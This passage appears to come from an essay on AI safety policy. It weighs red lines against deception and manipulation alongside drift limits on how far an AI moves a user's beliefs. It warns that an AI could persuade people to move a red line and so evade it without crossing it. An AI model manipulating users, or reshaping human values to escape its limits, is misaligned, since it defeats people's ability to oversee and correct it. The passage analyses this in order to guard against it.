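Zeng and colleagues want firm red lines against deception and manipulation, which would restrict the kind of influence rather than the amount. A ban on deception would rule out a lie that moved Alice by only 0.02, which a drift limit might allow. It would not rule out the questions that Rahman's chatbots asked, because those questions deceived nobody. A developer could use both the red lines and a drift limit, together with a path-specific objective so that the AI has less to gain by testing them.

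Under super co-alignment, humans and AI revise their values together, and this could change the red lines meant to control the process, including people's idea of what counts as manipulation. If an AI can persuade people to move a red line, it can do what the line used to prohibit without crossing it. The rule for changing red lines would therefore have to stay outside the joint revision, and people would need to be able to enforce it without the AI's agreement.
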